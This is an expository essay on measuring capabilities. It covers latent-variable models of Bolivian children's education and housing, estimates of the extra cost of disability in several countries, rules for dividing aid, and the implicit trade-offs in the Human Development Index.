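A woman who has given up applying for jobs gets no offers to refuse, so a record of refused offers may understate her options. Counting every vacancy as an option can overstate them. Robeyns describes women in a patriarchal community who are fit to work and live within reach of jobs in the city, but whose men aggressively insist that a woman's place is at home. The jobs are formally open to these women, but the consequences of taking one may be so severe that the capability hardly exists. A good record would therefore have to include the consequences of taking each option and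 whether the person knows the option exists.

Rewards would easily corrupt this record. An offer costs little if the person refuses it, so an optimizer that gained credit for every alternative would look for offers that people would predictably refuse. An employment agency could offer night shifts to single parents. A relief agency could record starving people as fasting by offering them food it knew their religion forbade. Counting only accepted offers would prevent this, but it would leave out the untaken options that the method was supposed to capture.

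### When functionings are enough

These difficulties strengthen the case for measuring functionings rather than untaken options. Robeyns adds reasons unrelated to data. People need some functionings, such as education and mental health, to make choices at all. Some capabilities exist only if enough people choose the matching functioning. For example, a child is protected from measles only if most other parents have their children vaccinated. Some theories of justice also hold people responsible for their choices, but in practice it is often impossible to find out why someone ended up badly off.

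Functionings also suit an optimizer because an auditor can check them. A child's weight is harder to fake than her mother's opinion of what the child could have eaten. Functionings are a reasonable target where almost nobody would refuse them, as with safety from assault or infant nutrition. In other cases, a system that maximizes them would disregard people's refusals, for example by feeding someone who is fasting.

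Whether we measure functionings or capabilities could also change where money goes. In Al-Janabi's survey, people with and without degrees reported similar functionings, but those with degrees reported higher capabilities. Functionings varied more with health than capabilities did. Al-Janabi cautiously suggests that health care may look like the better investment if the aim is to raise functionings, and education if the aim is to raise capabilities. Part of this contrast may come from how people interpreted the questions. Respondents who disregarded their illness when judging what they could do would make capabilities look less dependent on health than they are.

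## Can capabilities be inferred statistically from what people achieve?

Functionings are easier to check than untaken options, so some economists use them as evidence about the options. They treat a capability as a latent variable that affects several things a survey can record. A child with a real opportunity to get an education will tend to read, do sums and move up a class each year. Each of these is weak evidence alone, because a child with a good school nearby may still struggle to read. But if all three are correlated across thousands of children, they probably have a common cause. *Going Beyond Functionings to Capabilities* (Krishnakumar, 2007) presents a statistical model based on this idea, in which capabilities can also affect one another.

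### One capability and three functionings

Suppose a survey records each child's reading (*y*₁), arithmetic (*y*₂) and progress through school (*y*₃), all scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Measurement equations link these functionings to *c*, the child's unobserved capability to be educated:

*y*₁ = *λ*₁*c* + *e*₁
*y*₂ = *λ*₂*c* + *e*₂
*y*₃ = *λ*₃*c* + *e*₃

Each *λ*, called a loading, is the strength of the link. Each *e* covers everything else that affects that functioning, such as an illness on the day of the reading test.

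Since *c* has no natural unit, the statistician gives it a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 as well. She also assumes that the *e* terms are unrelated to *c* and to each other. Two functionings can then correlate only because both depend on *c*, and their correlation equals the product of their loadings. If reading correlates at 0.56 with arithmetic and 0.48 with progress, and arithmetic correlates at 0.42 with progress, then

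*λ*₁² = (*λ*₁*λ*₂ × *λ*₁*λ*₃) / (*λ*₂*λ*₃) = (0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64

The loading for reading is therefore 0.8, and the same method gives 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for progress.

Two functionings would not have been enough, because they have only one correlation between them and the model needs two loadings. Three give exactly as many correlations as loadings, so the model reproduces the data perfectly and no information is left to test it. A fourth functioning would give six correlations for four loadings. Researchers might then find from the two spare correlations that a single common cause does not explain the data, but they could not use them to identify what the common cause is.

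The statistician can now estimate *c* for each child. With these loadings, the best estimate, called a factor score, is 0.52*y*₁ + 0.32*y*₂ + 0.22*y*₃. It gives the most weight to the functioning most closely related to *c*. If the assumptions hold, it accounts for 77% of the variation in *c*.

A structural equation adds the causes of the capability:

*c* = *γ*₁*x*₁ + *γ*₂*x*₂ + *d*

Here *x*₁ might be the number of schools nearby and *x*₂ the mother's education, while *d* covers causes the survey missed. Statisticians call this combination a MIMIC model, for "multiple indicators, multiple causes". A full structural equation model can also include equations in which one capability affects another, as when better health helps a child learn. The structural equation also gives a second way to score people, by predicting *c* from its causes and ignoring what the person has achieved.

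### Knowledge and housing in Bolivia

Krishnakumar and Ballon (2008), in *Estimating Basic Capabilities*, applied such a model to 5,313 Bolivian children aged 7 to 14, using a 2002 national household survey. They estimated two capabilities, knowledge and living conditions. The indicators of knowledge were literacy, level of education, and "schooling for age", which divides a child's completed years of school by the number of years since she turned six. A ten-year-old who has completed three years scores 75%. The indicators of living conditions were the home's building materials, water, sanitation and electricity, how crowded it was, and whether it had a kitchen.

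The table shows the main influences on each capability. Each number is how many standard deviations the capability changes when the influence rises by one standard deviation. A dash means that Krishnakumar and Ballon report no significant effect.

| Influence | Knowledge | Living conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The other capability | 0.075 | 0.129 |
| Mother's education | 0.171 | 0.134 |
| Father's education | – | 0.160 |
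| Number of schools in the municipality | 0.200 | – |
| Number of classrooms in the municipality | −0.273 | – |
| Living in a main city | 0.044 | 0.085 |
| Monthly spending per person | – | 0.457 |
| Share of variation explained | 6.5% | 44.1% |

Each capability appears to help the other a little. The model passed most of the usual tests of fit, but it explained very little of the variation in knowledge. Krishnakumar and Ballon attribute this to literacy and level of education, which varied too little between the children. The sample contributes to the problem because it includes only children enrolled in primary school. It leaves out children who get no education, even though the study is about whether children are able to get one.

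Krishnakumar and Ballon name the mother's education as the strongest influence on knowledge, although the figures for schools and classrooms are larger. They play down the negative effect of classrooms because each additional classroom makes almost no difference, but a municipality may have many classrooms. Places with more schools also tend to have more classrooms, so the model may not have separated the two effects well.

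Conversion factors pose a more serious difficulty. Krishnakumar and Ballon put schools and parents' education in the structural equations, as causes of capability. They put being indigenous, being poor and having to work in the measurement equations, as influences on how far children turn a capability into an achievement. Indigenous children achieved less on all three indicators of knowledge than other children with the same estimated capability. The model therefore gives an indigenous child a higher capability score than an otherwise similar child with the same results, because she reached those results despite a disadvantage.

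Under Sen's definition, however, an obstacle that a child cannot remove shrinks her capability set. If her teachers speak a language she barely understands, she has fewer opportunities to learn, and it is wrong to credit her with opportunities she failed to use. An optimizer that sent help to the children with the lowest capability scores would pass over her in favour of a classmate with identical results. Moving the variable into the structural equation would prevent this, but the data cannot determine where it belongs, because anything that lowers all the indicators produces the same correlations whether it reduces the capability or hinders its use.

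The same ambiguity affects comparisons between regions. Potosí ranked last of Bolivia's nine departments in educational achievement, but tied for fifth in estimated knowledge capability. Krishnakumar and Ballon suggest a gap like this might mean people are not fully using their opportunities. It could equally mean that poverty and child labour leave children with fewer opportunities than the model estimates.

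Krishnakumar and Ballon also stress that the scores only rank children. An optimizer could use them to find the lowest-ranked children, but not to judge whether a small gain for one child outweighs a larger gain for another.

### Capability or taste?

The central objection to these models is that people's functionings may be correlated because of what they want. Suppose that children's capability and their enthusiasm for school are unrelated and contribute equally to reading, arithmetic and progress. The common factor is then half capability and half enthusiasm. The correlations can still be 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, so the loadings and the fit are unchanged. The factor score still accounts for 77% of the variation in the common factor, but for only 38% of the variation in capability. A bored child at an excellent school and a keen child at a terrible one may both score near the average. Extra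 indicators won't help if enthusiasm affects them in the same way.

For a seven-year-old, the tastes that matter are mostly her parents'. Krishnakumar and Ballon use the mother's education as a proxy for the value that society places on education, so part of what they call knowledge capability reflects other people's values. This is defensible for a child, because her opportunities depend on whether her family wants her to go to school. In a model of adults, counting values as part of capability would confuse wanting something with being able to have it.

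Past choices are harder to classify. A man who left school at fifteen to play in a band may now have little education, a low income and poor housing. A factor behind all three would reflect his choice at fifteen, but it might also describe his present options fairly well, since many jobs are now closed to him. It would not show what options he had at fifteen. That omission is a mistake only if the measure is meant to cover what people have ever had the chance to do, rather than what they can do now.

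In *Measuring welfare* (2011), Anand, Krishnakumar and Tran tried to remove the influence of personality. In 2007, 976 adults in five urban areas of Argentina answered a Spanish version of the British capability questionnaire. Because cheerfulness can inflate answers about both satisfaction and opportunities, the model lets a latent personality variable affect both. The researchers inferred this variable from respondents' ratings of their own traits. They also used income and other social and economic circumstances to isolate differences in capabilities that satisfaction did not cause.

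Six things were still significantly linked to life satisfaction, in decreasing order of importance: empathy, self-worth, basing one's idea of a good life on one's own judgement, expecting discrimination, safety and stress. As in the British survey, personality doesn't seem to explain the whole link, although correcting for it might not account for lowered expectations. Several of the six are also states of mind. Feeling worthless may well limit what a person can do, but asking whether she feels worthless doesn't show which options she has.

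### Testing the method on simulated people

Surveys cannot show whether a common factor reflects capability or taste, because nobody knows the respondents' true capability sets. *Estimating Capabilities with Structural Equation Models* (Krishnakumar and Chavez-Juarez, 2016) avoids this problem by using simulated people whose capability sets are known. It generates them with an agent-based model, a computer program in which each simulated individual follows their own rules.

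The simulated people differed in their characteristics, behaviour, capability sets and decisions, so two people with the same options could end up with different functionings. The researchers fitted a MIMIC model to the simulated data, estimated each person's capabilities, and compared the estimates with the true ones.

The simulated people behaved according to rules unrelated to the equations of the MIMIC model. If the simulation had used those equations, the test would have been much too easy, because the model's assumptions would have been true by construction. For example, a common factor would have been pure capability, with no taste mixed in.

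Krishnakumar and Chavez-Juarez conclude that structural equation models can "coherently estimate the true capabilities". They also found that predicting capabilities from their causes gave better estimates than the usual factor scores, which draw on people's achievements. This is surprising at first, since the better estimates left out what people had achieved.

The earlier example suggests an explanation. When the common factor is half taste, factor scores account for 38% of the variation in capability. A prediction based on schools and mothers' education doesn't reflect taste, as long as these causes affect only the child's opportunities. The prediction is more accurate than the factor scores if these causes explain 60% of the variation in capability, but less accurate if they explain only 20%.

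The prediction therefore works well only if the survey records the main causes of capability. In Bolivia, the recorded causes explained 6.5% of the variation in the knowledge factor. Even if half of that variation came from taste, they would explain only 13% of the variation in knowledge capability, well below 38%. Living conditions would be a better candidate, because the recorded causes explained 44% of the variation in that factor.

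The prediction also fails if a cause affects what people want. Educated mothers may make their children keener on school as well as better able to attend, and the prediction would count both effects as capability. It cannot detect hidden obstacles either, because it gives the same score to everyone with the same recorded circumstances. A girl whose father secretly forbids her to study would score as highly as a girl next door with the same kind of family and school. Burchardt and Le Grand's comparison of similar people has the same weakness.

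Chávez-Juárez and Krishnakumar (2021), in *CapMod*, later created a more general test, using a simulated society calibrated to the Mexican economy. They published its code and 25 simulated datasets, so other researchers can test their own methods on simulated people whose capabilities are known. They caution that a method may not work in every kind of society. A simple average of functionings could do well in their simulation, where functionings and capabilities are closely related, but could fail in a society where people achieve much less than they are capable of.

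This caution applies to any success in a simulation. If people's achievements nearly match their capabilities, almost any estimate based on achievements will look accurate, but there is little need for one because the achievements themselves could serve as the measure. Estimation is harder when people with similar options live very differently, or when people with different options live alike. Researchers could use the published code to test how far tastes can vary, or how many obstacles can go unrecorded, before the estimates become inaccurate. They could also add to the simulation an agency that spends money to raise the scores, and check whether people's capability sets grow.

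### Estimating the most a person could achieve

In a latent-variable model, a person's achievements tend to rise with her capability, but the model has no separate term for options she declined. Henderson and Follett (2020), in *A Bayesian framework for estimating human capabilities*, draw on stochastic frontier analysis, which can include one. Economists developed this technique to compare what a firm produces with the most it could produce from the same inputs. For a person, the basic equation is

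*y* = *f*(*x*) + *v* − *u*, where *u* is never negative

Here *y* is what the person achieves, and *f*(*x*) is the frontier, the most that somebody with resources and characteristics *x* could normally achieve. Luck and measurement error, *v*, can raise or lower the result, while the shortfall *u* can only lower it. The frontier thus represents capability, separately from achievement.

Nobody observes *u* or *v*, so the method distinguishes them by the shapes of their distributions. Luck should put about as many people far above the expected result as far below it. If many people are far below and few are far above, the method attributes the difference to *u*. This works only if the assumptions about the two shapes are right.

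A Bayesian version starts with a probability distribution for each unknown quantity and updates it using the data. For each person, it produces a range of values with probabilities instead of a single number. An optimizer could then act more cautiously when the range is wide.

Dividing a person's achievement by the frontier estimates how efficiently she converts her resources into functionings. Suppose two women have the same income and education, and the frontier for nourishment is 10 for both. Each reaches a level of 6, so both are 60% efficient. But one is fasting, while the other has a parasitic disease that prevents her from absorbing her food. The fasting woman could have reached 10, but the sick woman could not have exceeded 6, so the model overstates her capability.

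Adding the disease to *x* would correct the second woman's frontier, but researchers can add only obstacles that somebody has recorded. The model includes the effects of unrecorded obstacles in *u*, as though people had failed to use an opportunity. The error is likely to be largest for people with rare illnesses or unusual disabilities, who have the strongest claim to extra help. The Bolivian model has a similar problem with indigenous children. In both cases, whose options look small depends largely on what the researcher counts as a limit on people's options.

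Henderson and Follett, in *Targeting social safety net programs on human capabilities*, use capability estimates to decide who should receive aid. The estimates come from Bayesian additive regression trees, a machine-learning method that adds together the predictions of many small decision trees. It can detect characteristics that matter only in combination with others, without anyone specifying the combinations in advance. Using simulated data and data from a field experiment in Indonesia, the researchers compared their method with selecting people by income, by an estimate of income based on visible characteristics, and by community judgement. Their method selected a fundamentally different group of recipients, whom they describe as "arguably more disadvantaged". Confirming this would require knowing people's true capabilities, which are known only in the simulations.

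### When an optimizer changes the indicators

A latent-variable model describes how functionings vary when nobody is trying to change the score. In the first example, when a child's capability rises by one standard deviation, her factor score rises by 0.77 on average. But if an agency coaches her so that reading, arithmetic and progress each rise by one standard deviation, her score rises by just over 1 with no change in her capability. An agency trying to maximize the score therefore has no reason to prefer improving her capability to coaching her, and coaching may be cheaper.

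A government could raise the Bolivian indicators in several ways with little or no gain in people's capabilities. It could raise schooling for age by promoting every child each year, whether or not they had learned anything. Raising the housing score is almost as easy. Krishnakumar and Ballon score each home's floor, walls and roof between −1 and 1 and take the average. A house with an earth floor, unplastered mud-brick walls and a corrugated-iron roof scores −1, −1 and 0, which puts it in the lowest of three categories. Laying carpet, which counts as a high-quality floor, raises the average to 0 and moves the house into the middle category.

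Still, a better floor is itself an improvement, while an unearned promotion is not. *On the (Mis)Use of Composite Indices* (Millimet and Paloyo, 2026) explains the difference in terms of cause and effect. Some indicators are effects of a quantity that can't be observed directly, as answers to a financial quiz are effects of financial knowledge. Others make up the quantity, as possessions make up a household's wealth. Giving someone the quiz answers therefore doesn't increase her knowledge, but giving a household a cow increases its wealth.

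Krishnakumar and Ballon treat all their indicators as symptoms of an underlying quantity, although floors, rooms and taps seem to be parts of good living conditions. *Structural Equation Modeling with Latent Variables and Composites* (2025) describes the alternative of modelling the quantity as a composite, a weighted sum of its indicators. Improving a component then achieves at least something real. But an optimizer will favour whichever component raises the sum most easily, so the choice of weights is crucial.

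Scores can also mislead an optimizer that uses them to plan. For example, it might run a regression to estimate how a cash payment affects employment among people with the same capability score. Because the score is imperfect, these people may still differ in capability, and the estimated effect of the payment may wrongly include the effects of those differences. Millimet and Paloyo prove that no weighted sum of indicators can guarantee accurate estimates of every effect in such a regression, even with unlimited data. In their simulations and in data from the 2024 US election, the conclusions often depended on which index they used.

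Re-estimating the model after the optimizer has acted may not expose the problem. Suppose the agency coaches half of the children, chosen at random, and raises all three of their results by one standard deviation. Coaching gives the three functionings an additional common cause. In the new estimates, the loadings rise from 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 to 0.84, 0.77 and 0.70. The factor scores appear to account for 83% of the variation in capability, up from 77%, so the measure looks more reliable than before.

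Predicting capability from its causes would protect the score against coaching, but an optimizer could then change the causes. This is desirable if the causes expand people's options, as building a school in a remote village probably would. But the equations come from comparing places as they were, and an optimizer that treated the Bolivian estimates as causal effects would close classrooms to raise the knowledge score. To find out which causes have real effects, a government could build schools in randomly chosen municipalities and measure what the children there go on to achieve, using tests that do not count toward the score.

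## How much more does a disabled person need to reach the same options?

Capability scores that only rank people cannot show how much help each person needs. Economists who study disability measure that need in money, by estimating how much extra income would give a disabled person the same standard of living as a similar person without a disability. Apart from household size, disability is the conversion factor they have tried hardest to quantify.

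*A Literature Survey on the Additional Costs of Living* (2025) recounts Sen's distinction between two disadvantages that disabled people face. They often earn less, and they need more money to live as well as others. Income statistics reflect the lower earnings but not the greater need. They can even obscure that need, because they usually count disability benefits as income and ignore the costs those benefits are meant to cover.

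### From living standards to money

The most common method comes from Zaidi and Burchardt (2003), in *Comparing incomes when needs differ*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2005. They built on work by Richard Berthoud and colleagues from 1993. The researcher chooses an indicator of living standards, *S*, and estimates how it depends on income and disability:

*S* = *α* ln *Y* + *βD* + *γX* + *k*

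Here *Y* is household income, and *D* is 1 if someone in the household is disabled and 0 otherwise. *X* stands for other characteristics such as age, region and housing, and *k* is a constant. The logarithm means that an extra pound does more for a poor household than for a rich one.

Suppose that *α* is 0.5 and *β* is −0.15. Disability then lowers the standard of living by 0.15 at any given income. Raising income from *Y* to *Y*′ adds 0.5 × ln(*Y*′/*Y*), so the income that restores the lost standard satisfies

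0.5 × ln(*Y*′/*Y*) = 0.15
*Y*′/*Y* = exp(0.15/0.5) = exp(0.3) ≈ 1.35

The disabled person needs about 35% more income. In general, they need exp(−*β*/*α*) times as much income. This ratio is the same at every income, so full compensation would be £350 a month for someone on £1,000 and £1,400 for someone on £4,000. Flat-rate benefits are instead based on the assumption that the cost in pounds does not depend on income.

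A good indicator rises with income and is not something that disabled people want more or less than others do. Spending on home helps would be a poor choice, because some disabled people need a home help at any standard of living. Zaidi and Burchardt's main indicator was whether a household had any savings. Their data came from a 1996–97 British survey that scored the severity of people's disabilities from 0 to 22. A man who could not recognize a friend across the road, and had some trouble reading newsprint and following noisy conversations, scored 1.5.

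For single people below pension age, *α* was 0.753 and each point of severity lowered *S* by 0.035. Dividing the second number by the first gives an extra cost of 4.6% of income per point, or about 78% for someone with a score of 17. This division is accurate only for small costs. The exact formula implies that a person with a score of 17 needs 120% more income to catch up, and that her present income is worth 55% less to her than to someone without a disability.

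The estimate is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval is 1.7% to 7.5% per point, so even with simple multiplication, the cost at a score of 17 could be between 29% and 128% of income.

The estimated cost also depends on the indicator. For couples below pension age with one disabled partner, it was 4.3% per point when the indicator was savings, but 1.3%, and not statistically significant, when it was ownership of goods such as washing machines. A couple may have bought the washing machine before either partner became disabled, which would make the cost look too small. Savings can make it look too large, because someone who has earned little for years due to an illness may have no savings even if the illness costs her nothing extra. The method would then count her low past earnings as a present need.

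Zaidi and Burchardt then subtracted the estimated costs from people's incomes and recalculated poverty, using a poverty line of 60% of median income. The poverty rate rose from 35.1% to 60.8% among disabled people, and from 25.1% to 28.1% in the whole population. The increase is probably somewhat too large, because subtracting 78% of a person's income is too much if that income is worth 55% less to her. But the uncorrected poverty rate is clearly too low. Among pensioners, 30% had extra costs and received no benefit towards them.

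*A Monetary Approach to Capability Measurement of the Disabled* (Kuklys, 2004) connects such estimates to Sen's theory by setting out assumptions under which a household's income, adjusted for its needs, can represent its capability. Using this measure instead of ordinary income led to a "dramatic increase" in estimated poverty among British families with disabled members. Kuklys's 2005 book, *Amartya Sen's capability approach*, concludes that measuring capability adds most to ordinary income statistics when studying disabled people.

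### Estimates around the world

*Extra costs of living with a disability* (Mitra, Palmer and colleagues, 2017) searched three databases and found 20 studies that estimated these costs. Many more have appeared since. *Adjusting Estimates of Poverty for the Cost of Disability* (Doorley, Kakoulidou and Simon, 2025) used Irish survey data from 2022, and *Estimating the extra costs of disability* (Morris and Zaidi, 2020) compared adults aged 50 to 65 in 15 European countries. The American figure in the table comes from the National Disability Institute's *New brief highlights the extra costs of living for adults with disabilities*, and the Peruvian figure comes from the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB).

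| Place | Extra income needed, or extra cost as a share of income | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 52–59% | Doorley and colleagues |
| Peru | 47% | IDB |
| 15 European countries, adults with a work-related disability | 44% | Morris and Zaidi |
| United States, adults with a work-related disability | 28% | National Disability Institute |
| Malaysia | 23% | *A Literature Survey on the Additional Costs of Living* |
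| Cambodia | 19% | *A Literature Survey on the Additional Costs of Living* |
| Vietnam | 11.5% | *A Literature Survey on the Additional Costs of Living* |
| Tanzania | 10% | *A Literature Survey on the Additional Costs of Living* |
| Ethiopia | 6% | *A Literature Survey on the Additional Costs of Living* |
| Zimbabwe | 4% | *A Literature Survey on the Additional Costs of Living* |

The studies define disability differently and use different indicators, so the ranking is only rough. In most of them, the cost rises with severity and is higher for people who live alone. According to the literature survey, the cost is never below 20% of household income, but several of the estimates it lists are lower.

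Even within one country, estimates can differ greatly depending on the method. Doorley and colleagues also estimated the cost of disability from how Irish households divide their spending between goods. Economists compare households of different sizes by giving each member a weight, and this method implied that an additional adult's weight should be only 9% higher if that adult is disabled. If a second adult normally counts for half as much as the first, this raises a couple's needs by just 3%. The standard-of-living method put the cost at more than half of income, and adjusting for that cost raised the share of disabled people at risk of poverty from 21–27% to 65–76%. An agency that used the standard-of-living method would spend many times more on disabled people than one that used the spending method.

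### What people would buy if they could

Disability probably isn't really ten times as costly in Ireland as in Zimbabwe. Mont, Banks and colleagues (2023) explain in *Methods for Estimating the Impact of Disability Costs for Designing Inclusive Policies* that the standard-of-living method measures what households currently spend because of a disability, and poor households have little to spend.

Suppose two women who cannot walk each have £200 a week, and renting and maintaining a wheelchair costs £60. One pays for a wheelchair, so she can get about and has £140 left for everything else. The other lives where nobody supplies wheelchairs, so she is stuck at home and spends her £200 on the same food and furniture as her neighbours. By this method, the first woman has an extra cost of £60 and the second has none.

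A household may also go without something a disabled member needs because it cannot afford it, has never heard of it, or puts other members first. Each of these reduces both the measured cost and the disabled person's capability set. An optimizer told to reduce the extra cost of disability could therefore succeed by making wheelchairs unavailable. Mont and colleagues warn that a rise in the measured cost over time is also hard to interpret, since it could mean either that barriers have grown or that people can at last buy what they need.

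The alternative is to price what people would need to take part in society as equals. In the "goods and services required" method, a panel that includes disabled people, parents and rehabilitation professionals lists what is needed for each kind of disability, with help from focus groups, and then prices the list. One such study in Georgia found that the largest costs for disabled children were personal assistance and assistive technology. Some children needed both and others neither, so an average payment would have been too much for some families and far too little for others. Mont and colleagues suggest supplying or subsidizing these two directly and using cash for the smaller remaining costs.

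This method would correctly give the woman without a wheelchair a cost of £60. But Mont and colleagues concede that "need" has no hard scientific definition, so the panel has to negotiate it. People who have never seen a piece of equipment may not think to ask for it, and expectations differ between cultures, for instance over how much care a family should provide. If an AI system paid out whatever a panel listed, suppliers and claimants would have a reason to lengthen the list. Surveys of spending are less exposed to this pressure because people have to spend their own money.

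Asking disabled people what they spend is simpler, but it misses what the standard-of-living method misses, and people find it hard to say what their heating or rent would cost if they were not disabled. It can still pick up costs that the regressions don't. Zaidi and Burchardt found no significant extra cost for people whose main impairment was in seeing or hearing. In a 2004 Irish postal survey described in the literature survey, people with visual impairments reported extra costs averaging €81 a week. Only 248 of the 1,400 questionnaires came back, and people with high costs may have been more willing to reply, so neither result is conclusive.

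### What money cannot buy

Households cannot buy some options, however high their income. Mont and colleagues give the example of a disabled child who cannot attend her local school, whatever her parents earn, because it is inaccessible or refuses to admit her.

The formula's multiplier becomes enormous when income has little effect on the outcome. Suppose a researcher replaces savings with an indicator of whether people can get around their town. Disability still lowers it by 0.15, but because the streets have steps and no ramps, income hardly helps, and *α* is only 0.01 instead of 0.5. The multiplier becomes exp(15), so the disabled person would need over three million times as much income. If *α* were zero, no amount would be enough. The sensible response is to build ramps, but an optimizer that can only send cash would have to make an absurd payment or give up on the goal.

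Using savings as the indicator avoids absurd answers by ignoring the streets, so equal savings do not mean equal options. The method can put a price on the adapted tricycle Boris needs, but not on the rule that stops Chandra from cycling. Kuklys's interpretation of adjusted income as capability is reasonable for food, heating and equipment, which people buy. It is much weaker for education or moving around a city, which also depend on what others have built and whom they let in.

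### Dividing a budget between Ana and Boris

Even a perfect estimate of need would not determine who should get help. Suppose an agency has £2,350 a month to divide between Ana and Boris, who have no other income. Boris needs 35% more than Ana to live equally well. Dividing his income by 1.35 gives what economists call his equivalent income, the amount that would make Ana as well off as he is. Ana's equivalent income is the amount she receives.

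The agency might aim for the largest total capability. To add up capabilities, it needs a scale that converts equivalent income into capability, and the result depends on the scale it picks.

| What the agency does | Ana receives | Boris receives | Boris's equivalent income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes the total, with capability equal to equivalent income | £2,350 | £0 | £0 |
| Maximizes the total, with capability equal to its square root | £1,350 | £1,000 | £741 |
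| Maximizes the total, with capability equal to its logarithm | £1,175 | £1,175 | £870 |
| Makes their capabilities equal | £1,000 | £1,350 | £1,000 |

On the first scale, every pound does more for Ana, so she gets everything. With the square root, each extra pound adds less than the one before, so Boris gets some money, but still less than Ana because he needs more. Sen originally made this complaint about maximizing total satisfaction, and it still applies when capability replaces satisfaction. With the logarithm, which the standard-of-living equation uses, Boris gets the same amount as Ana and nothing extra for his disability.

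All three scales put Boris level with Ana when he has 35% more income than she does. They differ only in how they weigh a gain for one person against a loss for another, which is a moral question, so better data cannot show which scale is right. Under a scale that flattens out more sharply than the logarithm, Boris gets more than half the money, though never quite enough to bring him level with Ana. The inequality-aversion settings in some AI objectives have a similar effect.

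When one person's needs are very great, making capabilities equal can take much more from others than it adds to that person's equivalent income. If Boris needed nine times as much as Ana, an equal split would leave him with an equivalent income of £131. Making their capabilities equal would leave both at £235, so Ana would lose £940 to raise Boris's equivalent income by £104. Guaranteeing each of them an equivalent income of at least £200 would take less from Ana. Boris would receive £1,800 and Ana the remaining £550. But somebody has to choose the minimum, and each £1 added to it would take another £9 from Ana.

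All these rules treat Boris's disadvantage as fixed. But suppose he needs 35% more only because he has to take taxis, and the agency could make the local buses accessible for £100 a month. Ana and Boris could then split the remaining £2,250 equally and get £1,125 each. That is £125 more than each had, after Boris's taxi fares, under the rule that equalized their capabilities with cash alone.

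## What trade-offs does the Human Development Index hide?

Every rule for dividing money between Ana and Boris fixes how large a gain for one makes up for a loss to the other. An index of national progress that combines health, schooling and income also fixes how much of one makes up for a loss in another, though its readers seldom see these rates. The best known is the Human Development Index (HDI), a composite index, which means a fixed formula combines several indicators into one number. The economist Mahbub ul Haq launched it in 1990, with Sen's help, in the first Human Development Report of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). He wanted a figure as simple as national income that also reflected how long people live and how much schooling they get. The HDI omits everything else, including ecological considerations, an omission Sagar and Najam (1998) pointed out.

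### Calculating the index

Statisticians first put each component on a scale from 0 to 1, using fixed lower and upper bounds. Our World in Data's *Human Development Index* (2026) lists the current ones. Life expectancy *E* runs from 20 to 85 years. National income per person *Y* runs from $100 to $75,000 in 2021 prices, adjusted for differences in the cost of living. Schooling is the average of two measures: the mean years that adults have completed, *M*, out of 15, and the years that a child starting school can expect, *X*, out of 18. This gives a life index *L*, a schooling index *S* and an income index *I*:

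*L* = (*E* − 20)/65
*S* = (*M*/15 + *X*/18)/2
*I* = ln(*Y*/100)/ln(750)
HDI = ∛(*L* × *S* × *I*)

The index is the geometric mean of its three components, which is the cube root of their product. Income again enters as a logarithm, so an extra dollar counts for more in a poor country than in a rich one.

India's figures for 2025, from Hindustan Times' *India enters high human development category of UNDP for first time* (2026), are a life expectancy of 72.5 years, 7.3 mean and 13 expected years of schooling, and an income of $10,332. The calculation is:

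*L* = (72.5 − 20)/65 = 0.808
*S* = (7.3/15 + 13/18)/2 = 0.604
*I* = ln(103.32)/ln(750) = 0.701
HDI = ∛(0.808 × 0.604 × 0.701) = 0.699

UNDP's own figure is 0.700, and the difference comes from rounding in the inputs. This score puts India exactly at the threshold for "high human development" and 127th of 193 countries and territories. *India breaks into high human development league for the first time* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that Iceland is first with 0.975 and South Sudan last with 0.410. The global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) calls this the slowest progress since the index began, outside the pandemic years.

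A country's Human Development Index doesn't rise when an indicator increases beyond its upper bound. UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex HDI Table* (2025) lists 18.8 years of expected schooling for Argentina and an income of $75,827 per person for Brunei. Both figures are above their bounds, so increasing them further wouldn't raise either country's index.

### The price of a year of life

How much extra income would make up for a year less of life expectancy, leaving the HDI unchanged? Economists call this amount the marginal rate of substitution between life expectancy and income. It is the price that the formula implicitly puts on a year of life. To find it, take the logarithm of the HDI:

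ln HDI = ⅓ ln(*E* − 20) + ⅓ ln(ln(*Y*/100)) + ⅓ ln *S* + a constant

A small rise in life expectancy increases this by 1/(3(*E* − 20)) per year, and a small rise in income increases it by 1/(3*Y* ln(*Y*/100)) per dollar. Dividing the first by the second gives

Price of a life-year = *Y* ln(*Y*/100)/(*E* − 20)

Schooling and the index's upper bounds cancel out of the formula for the price of a year of life expectancy. In a country with an income of $1,000 and a life expectancy of 60, the price is 1,000 × 2.303/40, or about $58. In a country with an income of $50,000 and a life expectancy of 82, it is 50,000 × 6.215/62, or about $5,000. The formula is exact only for small changes, so making up for the loss of a whole year would take slightly more, about $61 in the first country and $5,400 in the second.

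The economist Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, drew attention to these prices after UNDP revised the index in 2010. He calculated them in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011) from 2008 data on income and life expectancy, using the index's bounds at the time. The price was $0.51 in Zimbabwe, less than 0.3% of income per person, $5.51 in Liberia, and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest price was over 17,000 times the lowest, although the richest country's income was only 460 times the poorest's. Zimbabwe is an extreme case because its income barely exceeded the lower bound then in use, where the price falls to zero. But Liberia's price was also under 2% of its income.

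Ravallion concluded that a poor country whose health care was collapsing could still raise its HDI with a little economic growth. This can also happen under the current formula. In the country with an income of $1,000 and a life expectancy of 60, 3% growth makes up for losing half a year of life expectancy. If income doubled, life expectancy could fall by nine years without lowering the HDI.

Income growth can also hide stagnation in health and schooling. Down To Earth's *Global human development progress hits 35-year low; 2030 target slips to 2060* (2026) reports that the world economy is still growing by about 2.3% a year, while gains in life expectancy have slowed and expected schooling has fallen in nearly a third of countries. For a country with India's figures, 2.3% more income per person raises the HDI by 0.001 even if health and schooling don't change, which is as much as the global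 HDI rose in 2025.

Schooling has the opposite problem. In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, the working paper behind his 2011 article, Ravallion (2010) found that the new formula valued extra schooling at many times its economic returns. With India's figures, the current formula values one more mean year of schooling at about $2,600, a quarter of income per person, or at 2.7 years of life expectancy. In UNDP's 2025 table, Georgia scores 0.844 and Romania 0.845, although Georgia has about half of Romania's income and a life expectancy 1.4 years lower. The scores are close because Georgia's children can expect 2.7 more years of school and its adults have completed 1.1 more.

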